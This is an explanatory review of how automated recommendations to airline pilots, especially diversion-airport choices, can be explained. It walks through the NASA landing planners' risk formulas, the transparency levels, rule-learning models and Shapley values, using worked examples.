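# Explaining automated recommendations to pilots: which formats are known to work

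## What do automated systems recommend to pilots, and what is an explanation for?

Software on board an airliner flies much of the route, monitors the aircraft's systems and can propose what to do when a plan fails. A *recommendation* is an action or option that such a system proposes and the pilot may accept or reject. An *explanation* is anything the display shows with a recommendation to help the pilot judge it. Examples are the estimated chance that a landing will succeed, the reasons behind a rating, the causes that would change the outcome, a measure of the software's confidence in its output, or the underlying facts laid out for comparison. Researchers have tried several of these formats on professional pilots, mostly in simulators and often with about a dozen participants.

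Much of this research concerns one task, choosing an airport for a *diversion*, which is a landing somewhere other than the planned destination, usually because of a technical failure, a medical emergency or bad weather. Diversions are rare. The 32 professional pilots in a simulator study by Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), *Beyond Recommendations*, had a median of 2,500 flight hours but had carried out a median of only 1.5 diversions. So most pilots get little practice at the task, and would have just as little chance to learn from experience when a diversion tool tends to be wrong.

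### A diversion from start to finish

One scenario in that study is based on a pilot's experience. An airliner is flying from Sharm El Sheikh in Egypt to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, the crew learns that a power outage has closed Hamburg airport for at least a few hours.

The pilot-in-command, normally the captain, has the final say and bears full responsibility for the flight. This point came up repeatedly when Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*. The second pilot contributes and may challenge the captain. The airline and air traffic control provide information and express preferences.

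Fuel limits how long a crew has to decide where to land. *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske and colleagues, 2016) opens with Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378, which ran out of fuel in July 2000. The aircraft had left Crete for Hanover, but its landing gear would not retract. The extended gear increased fuel consumption, so the crew decided to land in Vienna, which was closer. The copilot then calculated that they had less fuel than they first thought, but they continued towards Vienna without landing at any of the airports on the way. The engines stopped, and the captain glided the aircraft to a landing 600 metres short of the runway. A few people had minor injuries. The accident report listed the failure to develop alternative strategies as one of the reasons for the accident.

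Airlines teach decision routines to prevent this kind of fixation. The best established in Europe is FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. It came out of a working group that Lufthansa set up with the German Aerospace Center in 1992. Hörmann (1994) presented it in *FOR-DEC* as a framework for training airline crews.

For the Hamburg flight, the *facts* the crew needs include the closure, the aircraft's position, the fuel on board and the state of every airport within reach. Routine weather reports (METARs) and a recorded broadcast from each airport (ATIS) give wind, visibility and cloud. Notices (NOTAMs) list closed runways or broken equipment. Runway data show whether the aircraft can stop in the available length. Pilots have tools for all of this, but Zhang and colleagues describe them as often cumbersome and not integrated with each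 other.

The *options* include Hanover, Berlin, Leipzig, Dresden and Düsseldorf. The crew then weighs the *risks and benefits*. Hanover is the usual alternate for Hamburg and has good ground connections for the passengers. Berlin, Leipzig and Dresden lie along the route, and their weather is slightly worse but workable. The company also has preferences. Both pilots who tried out the scenario before the main study asked about them, so the researchers decided to tell anyone who asked that the airline would prefer Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

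Next comes the hyphen in FOR-DEC, which its inventors included to make the crew stop and consider whether anything essential is missing. Here, the crew still needs to consider that every other flight bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land, and that many of those crews will think of Hanover first. In the real event, Hanover filled up.

After the pause, the captain makes the *decision*. In the *execution* step, the crew settles who does what, when and how. For example, one pilot might fly while the other arranges the new route with air traffic control. In the *check* step, the crew reviews whether everything is still in order, such as whether the new airport can still take the aircraft and whether the fuel is lasting as planned.

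FOR-DEC prescribes how crews should decide, but it isn't evidence of how they actually decide. Soll and colleagues knew of no evaluation of FOR-DEC or any alternative routine in real flight operations. They sent pilots a short questionnaire and got 14 replies. Eleven praised the routine for complex situations or those where a crew needs structure, and eight for situations with enough time. Respondents thought it would only get in the way if there was a fire on board and an airport close by. Some pilots also said during simulator sessions that crews use it to justify a decision they have already made.

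These steps involve more work than the list shows. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, broke the same task down with the help of pilots and other experts before they tested a NASA planning tool. Their breakdown includes how much damage has changed what the aircraft can do, how well the aircraft can brake on the runway surface, and how much cloud and terrain lie along each new route. Near the end, the pilot also decides which factors are essential in the current situation. For example, a hospital near the airport matters a great deal if a passenger is having a heart attack, but hardly at all if the problem is that Hamburg has lost its power supply.

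A recommendation reduces all of this to one answer. The software in the Hamburg scenario scored each airport on a set of criteria, such as the fuel remaining on arrival, and added up the weighted scores. An unmet criterion lowered an airport's total more than a comfortably met one raised it. Hanover ranked highest. Traffic was not among the criteria, so congestion at Hanover could not have lowered its rank. The pilot receives the decision, the D of FOR-DEC, ready-made and has to recover enough of the facts, options, and risks and benefits to know whether to believe it. An explanation is meant to supply that information.

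### Facts, alerts, recommendations and commands

Much of what a cockpit display shows needs no explanation of this kind, because it proposes nothing. A *display of facts* reports a state and leaves the pilot to draw the conclusion. The hydraulic pressure gauge is an example. One of the pilots whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that he does not work out whether 260 or 280 bar is correct; he looks whether the reading is in the green range. (The green range is already a small piece of interpretation, which is why the gauge is quick to use.)

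An *alert* draws attention to a condition that requires action. When a system fails, a modern airliner warns the crew and often displays the matching checklist automatically. The crew still has to notice when, in rare cases, the checklist does not fit the problem.

"Divert to Hanover" is a *recommendation*. The pilot can take it, leave it or ask for the next airport on the list.

Unlike other recommendations, a *command* is something the pilot is supposed to obey at once. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes dangerously close, issues an order such as "Climb, climb". International rules require the pilot to follow the order unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, even if an air traffic controller has just said the opposite. The pilot has only seconds to react, and taking in an explanation would use up that time.

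Some systems go beyond commands and act on their own or block the pilot from acting, and the interviewed pilots disliked this idea. One recalled a project whose engineers wanted to stop the aircraft from entering forbidden airspace. He accepted an alert about the area ahead but did not want to be kept out of it, because the mission might be inside it.

Explanations matter most for recommendations because the pilot has the authority to refuse them and usually has some time to think. The same pilot said that when a system's proposal differed from his own view, he would need to understand why, and then be able to conclude either "oh yes, you are right" or "no, here, do like that". An explanation therefore needs to help pilots reject a recommendation as well as accept one.

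### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, the pilot's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is behaviour, which here means accepting the system's recommendations. The two often go together, but a pilot may distrust a tool and follow it anyway because time is short, or trust it and still reject a particular airport it recommends.

Engineers often aim for *calibrated* trust, which is trust that matches what the system can actually do. The term comes largely from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See. Zhang, Storath and colleagues, in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, caution that this goal for decision support rests mostly on controlled studies. Calibration also has a logical limit, because it describes the pilot's general opinion of the tool, but the pilot has to decide whether to rely on each recommendation. A pilot may know that a planner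 is right nine times in ten and still have no idea whether its current recommendation is wrong.

For a single recommendation there are four basic cases:

| | Pilot accepts | Pilot rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Older papers call overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out a similar grid and add a fifth case, in which the operator rightly rejects bad advice but then picks something that is also wrong. For example, a crew might rightly turn down Hanover because of the traffic, then choose an airport beyond its fuel range.

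The grid shows why a pilot who always agrees with a system adds no safety check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner names a suitable airport in 90 of 100 diversions. If the pilot accepts every recommendation, 90 diversions go to a suitable airport and none of the ten errors is corrected. The pilot may know about the traffic at Hanover but doesn't use that knowledge in the decision. A second pilot catches six of the ten errors, finds a suitable airport each time, and wrongly rejects two good recommendations for bad alternatives, which brings the total to 94. A third, more suspicious pilot catches eight errors but wrongly rejects twelve good recommendations, which brings the total to 86, worse than accepting every recommendation.

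Zhang and colleagues report that in controlled studies people and AI together often perform worse than one of them alone. They attribute this to people relying on the AI when it is wrong and overriding it when it is right. Airlines already put two pilots in the cockpit for redundancy, which one interviewed pilot described as "two sets of eyes and brains". Two judgments protect against error only if they can differ and the correct one tends to prevail.

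### Situation awareness and transparency

To catch the error in the Hanover recommendation, the pilot has to understand the software and also have what psychologists call *situation awareness*. The standard account, which Mica Endsley published in 1995, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. On the Hamburg flight, the pilot has to perceive that Hamburg has closed and Hanover is open, understand that the closure also affects everyone else on the way to Hamburg, and project that Hanover will be full by the time the aircraft gets there. A pilot who stops at the first level reads every fact on the screen correctly but misses the error.

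Chen and colleagues, working largely at the US Army Research Laboratory, applied these levels to the *transparency* of software, meaning how far a display shows what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. They developed the model with robots and unmanned vehicles in mind, but aviation studies now often cite it. At the first level, the display shows the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. The second level adds the reasoning behind the action and the constraints the system took into account. The third adds the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

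For a diversion, the first level might read "Hanover". The second would state that the weather is good and the ground connections to Hamburg are short. The third could give the chance of landing at the first attempt, the kind of figure the NASA planners produce. These levels fit the questions pilots are already known to ask about the flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along its route. Ho and colleagues repeat those questions: "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

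The two models differ in one respect that matters for design. In Endsley's account the levels build on each other, so a pilot cannot project a situation without first understanding it. Chen and colleagues regard their levels of transparency as separate aspects that need not build on each other, and under time pressure an operator may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues go further in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, arguing that an answer to "why" may even do harm if reading it delays the decision too long. This argument is plausible, but the 2014 report supports it only with reasoning and includes no tests. In the Hamburg case, "Hanover, high chance of a safe landing" would satisfy the first and third levels, but a pilot who never sees the criteria has one clue fewer that traffic is not among them.

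More transparency also gives operators more to read. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, though they think the software can offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator.

They also say that transparency should not be expected to raise trust. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, a sensible operator will trust the system less, and the display has worked as intended. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports on two studies of military displays built on the model. Greater transparency could improve performance. It also raised trust, but trust rose no further when the display also showed uncertainty. Judged by trust alone, the uncertainty information would have seemed useless.

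### What it means for an explanation to work

An explanation format works if pilots decide better with it than with the recommendation alone. More of them should accept the advice when it is right, and more should reject it and find a better option when it is wrong, in the time available.

The standard is hard to apply because most diversions have no single correct answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked four other professional pilots beforehand how they would decide in each scenario, and why. The four mentioned the traffic at Hanover unprompted, which gave the researchers some reason to treat Hanover as the weaker choice. In this field, "wrong" advice usually means a recommendation that leaves out a fact a well-informed pilot would consider decisive.

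Ratings of trust and preference cannot replace the comparison. A pilot may like an explanation because it is clear and well written, even when the recommended airport is wrong. Zhang and colleagues report from studies in other fields that explanations tend to induce blind trust, even among domain experts. A higher rate of agreement is also ambiguous. If every recommendation in an experiment is sound, more agreement means better decisions within that experiment, but it doesn't show whether pilots understood the explanation or stopped checking.

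## How does a success probability differ from reasons and causes?

Two NASA programs rate possible landing sites, and researchers have used both to test different explanations on pilots. The Emergency Landing Planner (2007 to 2012) was a cockpit aid for serious emergencies such as fire, structural damage or failed flight controls. Its successor, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (2013 to 2017), ran at a ground station and also handled bad weather, sick passengers and less critical failures, according to slides by Brandt, Russell and colleagues for *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. Ho and colleagues built their displays on the Emergency Landing Planner, while Sadler and colleagues used the successor, which contains the older program's algorithm.

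Both studies presented each option with one overall figure. A pilot can see from the figure how good the option is supposed to be, but not why, or what would make it better or worse.

### How the planners rate an option

Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, published the original formulas in 2009. The planner looks for routes to the runways within range and estimates the chance of getting through each stage of the flight. For one straight leg of the route, the formula is:

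chance of success = (c × w^S)^D

Here *c* is the chance of keeping control of the aircraft over one nautical mile, and *w* is the chance that an undamaged aircraft gets through one mile of light weather. *S* is the severity of the weather, from 1 for light to 5 for extreme, and *D* is the length of the leg in miles. The planner multiplies the probabilities for the legs together and includes another factor for every turn, because a damaged aircraft may be hard to turn. It also multiplies by 0.99 for every mile, in case the damage gets worse on the way, which favours nearby airports.

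The success probability for the approach includes a factor for cloud and a factor for visibility. An instrument approach has a decision altitude, typically 200 feet above the ground, at which the crew must either see the runway or climb away. A cloud base at least 1,000 feet above that altitude does not lower the probability. As the cloud base drops from there to the decision altitude, the cloud factor falls linearly to zero. The visibility factor also falls linearly to zero as visibility drops from three miles to half a mile.

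The planner uses the rule of thumb that an aircraft needs about 40 feet of runway for every knot of touchdown speed, after subtracting the headwind. Water, snow or ice can double the requirement. A runway with 60% of the required length gets a factor of 0.60, and the planner multiplies this by similar factors for width, landing speed and crosswind.

The 2009 version of the planner counted failure at any of these stages as loss of life. It multiplied the chance of failure by the number of people on board, added people on the ground beneath the approach, and assigned a higher risk to landing at airports with poor emergency services.

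Taken literally, the success probabilities are far too low. Meuleau and colleagues set *w* to 0.9 by hand, so ten miles of light weather would leave an undamaged airliner with a 35% chance of getting through. A cloud base 500 feet above the decision altitude would halve that chance. Airliners handle both conditions every day. But the formulas only had to steer the search away from bad weather and rank airports sensibly, and a ranking can be right even if every number behind it is wrong. The paper calls the result a "rough means of ranking alternatives" and says the numbers were not meant to be shown to pilots.

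*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, describes the cockpit version of the planner that NASA tried in a simulator in 2010. A small text screen listed the options from lowest to highest risk. Under each option, it showed two-letter codes for the main risks, such as RL if the runway length was a problem and CE if the cloud base was close to the minimum.

### Facts, a probability, or reasons

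By 2014 the number was shown on the screen and had a new meaning. Ho and colleagues combined the risks en route, on the approach and on the runway into one chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt. They describe the combination as more than a simple sum. For example, bad weather does not make an approach unacceptable on its own, but it does when visibility is also poor.

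They compared three displays, each adding to the one before. The *Control* display gave the runway and its length, the type of approach, the distance, the airport's weather report and a map of the route. The *Value* display added a sentence with the chance of success and a colour. Blue stood for 90% and above ("excellent"), green for 76 to 89% ("good"), yellow for 56 to 75% ("fair"), orange for 41 to 55% ("poor") and red for anything lower ("unacceptable"). The *Logic* display also rated each phase of the flight with one of these words and gave a short reason, such as "Runway: Unacceptable – The landing crosswind is too high for a safe landing."

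Sadler and colleagues used the same three steps, but even their plainest display named a recommended airport and runway. In the 2014 study, the researchers shuffled the list of options, so a pilot with the plainest display could not tell which airport the planner preferred. The 2014 study therefore measured the effect of showing pilots the planner's ratings at all, while the later study measured the effect of adding an explanation to a bare recommendation.

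A crew that can't complete the first attempt normally *goes around*, meaning it climbs away and then tries again or flies elsewhere, so in both studies a 34% chance of success does not mean a 66% chance of a crash. The aircraft in the 2014 scenarios were undamaged, so this option was open. Ho and colleagues still had to explain this to their pilots during training. The mistake is easy to make, especially when the number appears in red beside the word "unacceptable", and because failure had meant deaths in the 2009 formulas.

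A crew shown only a 34% chance of landing can't tell how much a second attempt is worth, because that depends on why the first would fail. If the problem is gusts that come and go, each attempt might have an independent 34% chance, and three attempts would give the crew a 71% chance of landing. If the 34% instead reflects doubt about how thick the fog is, a crew that finds it too thick once will probably find it too thick again, and will have used up fuel in the meantime.

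The figure also differs from *system confidence*, the chance that the planner's judgment is correct. A planner working from an hour-old weather report might still show 85%. According to the slides by Brandt and colleagues, pilots found the successor's numeric output misleading, and the display then switched to verbal categories.

### Three airports and a sick passenger

The following invented example simplifies the planners by treating the three phases as independent, so that their chances can be multiplied. For airport A, the overall chance of success is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 56%.

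| Airport | En route | Approach | Runway | Overall | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 56% | Snow on the runway |
| B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 85% | Low cloud on the approach |
| C | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 86% | Storms on the way |

A passenger is seriously ill and needs a hospital. Only B has one nearby. The planner, like the version Ho and colleagues used, has no data on passengers or hospitals.

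With the probability alone, the pilot can rule out A, but B and C look equal. C's one-point lead means nothing because it depends on the assumption that the phases are independent. That assumption fails if, say, the same weather front causes storms on the way to C and gusts at its runway. Without it, the phase figures are compatible with anything from 84 to 90% for B and from 85 to 90% for C, so either could be ahead. A stays last because it could reach 60% at most.

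The wording on the NASA displays is also a problem. It presented the figure as the chance of completing "the approach and landing", but the figure also included the flight to the airport. For C, the chance of completing the approach and landing alone would be 95%. Most of C's risk comes from storms that the aircraft meets before the approach begins, so a pilot who read "86%" in that sentence would wrongly look for the trouble in the approach and landing.

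Rating each phase of flight separately would not distinguish B from C, because the 2014 colour bands count every phase figure of 0.90 or more as "excellent". Both airports would get "excellent" three times and "good" overall, shown as identical rows of blue. The pilot might also wonder why an option with three excellent phases is only good overall. Only the text of the reasons could separate the two airports, provided that it mentions the low cloud at B and the storms on the way to C. The ratings are useful for A, where "Runway: Fair" identifies the weak spot.

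The table gives both B and C a success probability of 0.90, but the two failures have different consequences. If the approach to B fails, the aircraft is already there, and another attempt might take 15 minutes. If storms block the way to C, the crew has to fly around them or choose another airport, perhaps with less fuel and fewer airports in reach.

If the nearest hospital to C is an hour away by road, the passenger would reach a doctor sooner from B, even after a go-around. Neither the probability nor the reasons indicate this, but plain facts about the airports can. The 2014 displays rated each airport's medical facilities from "excellent" to "unavailable", although the planner ignored these ratings. The ratings used the same five colours as the planner's risk figures, so a pilot who saw a blue "medical" rating beside a blue probability could easily think that the rating had affected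 the probability, although the training material warned that it had not.

A later version of the successor did take hospitals into account. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues report in the paper accompanying the slides that it scored airports on factors such as fuel, distance and services as well as risk, and that the operator could see and change the weight of each. In their example of a medical emergency, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. An operator who cared more about arrival time could raise that weight and run the search again.

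A score of this kind combines estimates of what will happen with judgments about what matters, so it is no longer a probability. An "86" would mean only that the airport scored well under the chosen weights.

Newer planners add other factors. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, describe one that weighs disruption to other air traffic along with risk to people on the ground. Avoiding disruption to other aircraft is still different from predicting that an airport like Hanover will fill up.

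### From reasons to causes

Airport A shows how the formats differ for a single option. If the aircraft touches down at 150 knots with no headwind, it needs 6,000 feet of dry runway under the 2009 rule. Snow doubles that to 12,000 feet. Airport A's runway is 7,200 feet long, which gives the factor of 0.60 (7,200 / 12,000).

| Format | What a display might show for airport A |
|---|---|
| Outcome probability | 56% chance of landing at the first attempt |
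| Reason statement | Runway: Fair. Braking is poor for a runway of this length. |
| Causal explanation | Snow doubles the distance the aircraft needs to stop. Clearing the runway would bring that distance back within the length available. |
| Counterfactual explanation | A would match C if its runway figure rose from 0.60 to about 0.92. |

The counterfactual runway figure is C's overall chance divided by A's other two factors, or 0.856 ÷ (0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.92. It is correct but nearly useless to a pilot, who can't change the runway factor directly. The factor could reach 0.92 with a headwind of 52 knots, which the crew can't arrange, or if the airport clears most of the snow. If the airport clears all of it, the runway factor rises to 1 and A moves from last place to first, with 93%. A crew with an hour to spare could radio the airport and ask whether ploughs are clearing the runway.

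So a counterfactual explanation is useful when it involves something that can change in the time available. It also leaves out whatever the score leaves out, such as airport A's lack of a hospital, which a clear runway would not change.

The reason statement comes closer to giving the cause, but it names the inputs that lowered the score, and these may not be causes of the outcome. Many philosophers hold that a *cause* is something that would change the outcome if it alone were changed. The snow happens to be both a reason and a cause, because it lowers the score and also lengthens the landing.

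Distance can be a reason for a low score without being a cause of the danger. The 2009 planner took off 1% per mile for worsening damage, so an airport 50 miles away lost about 40% of its chance from this term alone. "En route: Fair. The airport is far away" would be an accurate summary of the score. But distance doesn't itself weaken a wing or spread a fire. It stands in for other things, such as the time during which the aircraft's condition can get worse. With a fire on board, flying faster to the same airport would reduce the danger without changing this term in the score. A pilot who mistook the reason for a cause might rule out a faster route because it is a few miles longer.

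Knowing the cause also helps a pilot see what to leave alone. In a demonstration by NASA Ames Research Center (2011), the aircraft has a hole in its left wing and struggles to turn right. The planner proposes a route with a gentle right turn, 40 miles in radius. On the map this looks like a detour, and a pilot might be tempted to cut the corner. A pilot who knows that the damage limits right turns would see why the turn has to stay wide.

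In the 2010 simulator experiment, several crews flying damaged aircraft chose Colorado Springs because it had a 13,000-foot runway. The planner had ranked it low because of blowing snow and a strong crosswind. Meuleau and colleagues report that almost all of these crews lost control during the approach and landing and crashed fatally. The top-ranked option had only a 7,000-foot runway, but it had good visibility and a strong headwind straight down the runway, and the crews that chose it generally landed safely.

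Wind affects how much runway an aircraft needs, but separate codes for wind and runway length present them as independent points to weigh against each other. By the 40-foot rule, every ten knots of headwind reduces the runway needed by 400 feet, while a crosswind doesn't reduce it and makes the aircraft harder to control. An explanation that connected the two might have made the shorter runway look less frightening. This is a guess, because the experiment, which involved only five crews, compared the planner with simpler aids and did not test different explanations.

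### When the explanation is true and the model is wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the planner's model of the flight is roughly right. An explanation can describe the planner's calculation accurately and still mislead the pilot if the calculation omits a relevant factor or gives one the wrong weight.

Meuleau and colleagues found several such faults in their own risk model after the experiment. For an aircraft with a damaged rudder, which the pilot needs to keep the nose straight, the model put too little weight on crosswinds and gusts. It also put too little weight on speed at touchdown, although tyres are likely to burst at high speed, and it left out how rough the terrain was around the approach path. A crew with a damaged rudder might read "Runway: Good. The crosswind is within limits." That explanation could match the model's reasoning perfectly and still lead the crew to a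 runway where they can't keep the aircraft straight, and clearer wording would only make the mistake more convincing.

The planner assumed that the aircraft's handling stays the same after the damage, but Meuleau and colleagues describe a case where it changes. Damage to the left wing reduces its lift, so the aircraft tends to roll left. Fuel is also leaking from that wing. As the wing gets lighter, this tendency disappears, and eventually the heavier right wing makes the aircraft roll right. Whether the crew should prefer a crosswind from the left or the right therefore depends on when they will land. An explanation based on the aircraft's handling at the time of the decision could lead them to choose the wrong side.

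A list of the factors the planner considered can reveal an omission, as with the traffic at Hanover. The pilots in the experiment considered the terrain around the approach, and might have noticed that it was missing from such a list. At Colorado Springs, however, the planner was right about the wind, and most crews that overruled it in favour of the long runway crashed.

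## Which methods produce explanations, and which have been tested with pilots?

NASA's planners are fairly easy to explain because people wrote their formulas. If an airport's runway factor is 0.60 and its other factors are above 0.90, a few lines of code can find the lowest factor and print a sentence about the runway. Newer software often learns from examples instead, and what it learns may be spread over thousands of numbers in a neural network, none of which represents a runway or a storm by itself.

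Engineers can either train a model that people can read, or use one that people can't read and run a second program to explain it. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and eXplainable AI* (Degas, Islam and colleagues, 2022) calls the first method *ante-hoc* and the second *post-hoc*. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) adds a stage before the model exists, when engineers can examine the data.

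A second program adds the risk that its explanation misdescribes the model. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computed. A faithful explanation can still mislead when the model is wrong about the flight, as with the damaged rudder. An unfaithful one may give a sound reason for a recommendation that the model reached differently. For example, if a display justified Hanover by its light traffic, a factor the software never used, the pilot would have a reason to stop checking the one thing that was wrong.

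### Models that people can read as rules

A readable model can be a weighted sum, a decision tree or a list of IF–THEN rules. For example, a pilot might see this invented rule: "IF the landing margin is under 300 metres AND the crosswind is above 20 knots, THEN rank the airport low." The rule is part of the calculation, so showing it to the pilot can't misrepresent how the calculation works. The NASA planners and the scoring software in the Hamburg scenario are both readable models, and researchers showed pilots the output of both.

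Readable rules can still mislead pilots. A model may contain hundreds of rules, and several may apply at once, so a display that shows only one hides the rest. Rules learned from data can also use features that only correlate with what pilots want. If pilots in the training data tended to choose airports with several runways, the model may learn a rule about the number of runways, even though the pilots wanted the fire service and maintenance that large airports usually have. The rule would describe the model accurately, but it would be a poor guide at a large airport whose fire service is unavailable.

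Another problem with fixed limits is that they can treat a landing margin of 299 metres differently from one of 301. *Fuzzy* rules reduce this problem by letting a margin count as partly "short" and partly "adequate". *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (2025) uses a method of this kind to classify how closely flights kept to a continuous descent, in which an aircraft comes down without levelling off. The method uses 29 features of recorded flight paths and weather. According to the paper, producing explanations that aviation experts understand and that agree with known guidelines is still a challenge for the field.

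### A rule learner for choosing an airport

The German Aerospace Center is developing the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, a cockpit adviser whose tasks include choosing a diversion airport. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compares two rule-learning models and a neural network for that task.

The data came from an anonymous online survey of 46 professional pilots, which asked whether they were currently qualified on the Airbus A320 family. Each pilot saw twelve scenarios with three airports apiece and ranked the three. The aircraft was a fully working A320 at its maximum landing weight, so despite the word "emergency" in the title nothing was broken. Seven factors described each airport:

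- its distance from the planned destination
- a single value for landing performance, which combined the runway's condition with how the aircraft should perform on it
- the runway left over after braking
- crosswind
- tailwind
- remaining fuel
- the number of runways

The researchers chose extreme cases to find out which factors pilots care about most. They didn't ask why a pilot preferred an airport.

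Twelve scenarios are far too few to train a neural network, so the researchers recombined the airports into 7,140 scenarios, which is the number of ways to pick three airports from the 36 in the survey (12 × 3). The pilots had ranked at most twelve of these groups. For the others, a program found the most similar original scenario and calculated scores from the pilots' rankings of it, giving more weight to closer matches.

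All three models take in 21 numbers, seven for each airport, and pick the first, second or third airport. The rule learners start with a population of rules, keep and vary the ones that predict well, and discard the others. They differ in the shape of a rule's IF part. A *hyperrectangle* rule sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, which a person can read off directly. A *hyperellipsoid* rule applies when the inputs *x* fall inside a tilted oval region around a centre μ:

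(x − μ)ᵀ A⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ 1

The matrix *A* sets the region's size and tilt, so the rule can account for the fact that a short runway matters more in a tailwind. But with 21 inputs, the rule needs 21 numbers for the centre and 231 for the matrix, while a hyperrectangle rule needs 42 in total.

| Model | IF part of a rule | Accuracy | Accuracy where the label was the third airport |
|---|---|---|---|
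| Hyperellipsoid rules | Tilted oval region | 86.34% | 85.12% |
| Neural network | No rules | 82.20% | 80.82% |
| Hyperrectangle rules | Two limits per input | 78.33% | 75.77% |

Picking at random would score about 33%. The hyperrectangle rules reached 83.58% on the first airport in the list and did worst on the third, although an airport's position in the list should make no difference. Quintero Guzman and colleagues point out that such an imbalance could harm safety.

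The accuracy figures measure agreement with labels that the researchers' formula calculated, so a model with a perfect score would have reproduced the formula, including its mistakes about what pilots prefer. A model that imitated pilots perfectly would likewise reproduce their errors. The researchers also split the 7,140 scenarios at random, so the test scenarios include airports that also appeared in the training scenarios. How the models would perform on an airport outside the original 36 is unknown.

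Quintero Guzman and colleagues conclude that the hyperellipsoid rules offer the best balance of accuracy and transparency. Their data support the accuracy claim well. The transparency claim rests on the form of the rules, but they also describe the rules as difficult to interpret because of their geometry. Pilots will not read 252 numbers in a cockpit, so these most accurate rules would need a further explanation, much as the neural network does. The readable rules were eight percentage points less accurate. Pilots supplied the original rankings, but no pilot judged the rules, and the researchers leave tests of pilot interaction and trust to future work.

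### Shapley values

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it changed the model's output. One common tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula only approximates the model, and only near that case, so it may misrepresent how the model produced its output.

Another tool, SHAP, uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. The inputs take the place of the members. The calculation starts from an average case and replaces the average values with the real ones, one input at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on which inputs have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order. For input *i* out of *n* inputs:

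φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in *S*. *v(S)* is the output when the inputs in *S* have their real values and the rest have average ones. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in output when *i* also takes its real value.

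Airport B, the one with the hospital in the sick-passenger example, had chances of 0.97 en route, 0.90 on the approach and 0.97 on the runway. The planner multiplies these, and logarithms turn the product into a sum, where each phase changes the total by the same amount whatever the order. For the approach, the second bracket is therefore always −0.043. The first brackets add up to 1 (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3), so the long formula reduces to one subtraction.

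| Phase | Logarithm for B | Mean logarithm for A, B and C | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route | −0.030 | −0.052 | +0.02 |
| Approach | −0.105 | −0.062 | −0.04 |
| Runway | −0.030 | −0.187 | +0.16 |
| Total | −0.166 | −0.302 | +0.14 |

The mean total of −0.302 corresponds to an overall chance of 74%, and B's total of −0.166 corresponds to its chance of 85%. The method's main attraction is that the three values account for the whole difference between these totals. The values here are exact, but an exact calculation with the airport study's 21 inputs would involve more than two million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

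A pilot could not use these numbers in this form. A value of +0.16 on a logarithmic scale means that the runway multiplies the chance of success by about 1.17, and no crew should have to work that out in flight. A designer could make the results easier to read by running the calculation on the probabilities themselves, averaging over the three airports. The results are +2 percentage points en route, −3 on the approach and +11 on the runway, which together raise the average of 75% to B's 85%.

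The larger problem is the baseline, which is the average of the options. B's runway gets the highest value because A's snow-covered runway lowers that average. Once the pilot has ruled out A, the useful comparison is between B and C. With only those two in the average, B's values become +0.04 en route, −0.04 on the approach and −0.01 on the runway. The runway has gone from B's greatest strength to a slight weakness, although nothing at B has changed. A pilot who took "+11 runway" as a sign that B has the better runway would be wrong, because C's is slightly better.

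The original phase figures are enough to compare B directly with C. The hospital has no Shapley value because it was not used in the score. Like reason statements, Shapley values do not show what causes a landing to fail.

Kong and colleagues distinguish between the output of such a method, the explanation a user receives, and the interface that fits the explanation to a task. The Shapley calculation produces only the output. Someone still has to decide what the pilot should compare, and that choice mattered more here than the mathematics did.

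### Heat maps

An image model's inputs are thousands of pixels, so a list of numbers would be useless. A *heat map* colours the parts of the picture that affected the output most. One way to make it is to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another is to cover one patch of the picture at a time with a grey square and record how much the output changes.

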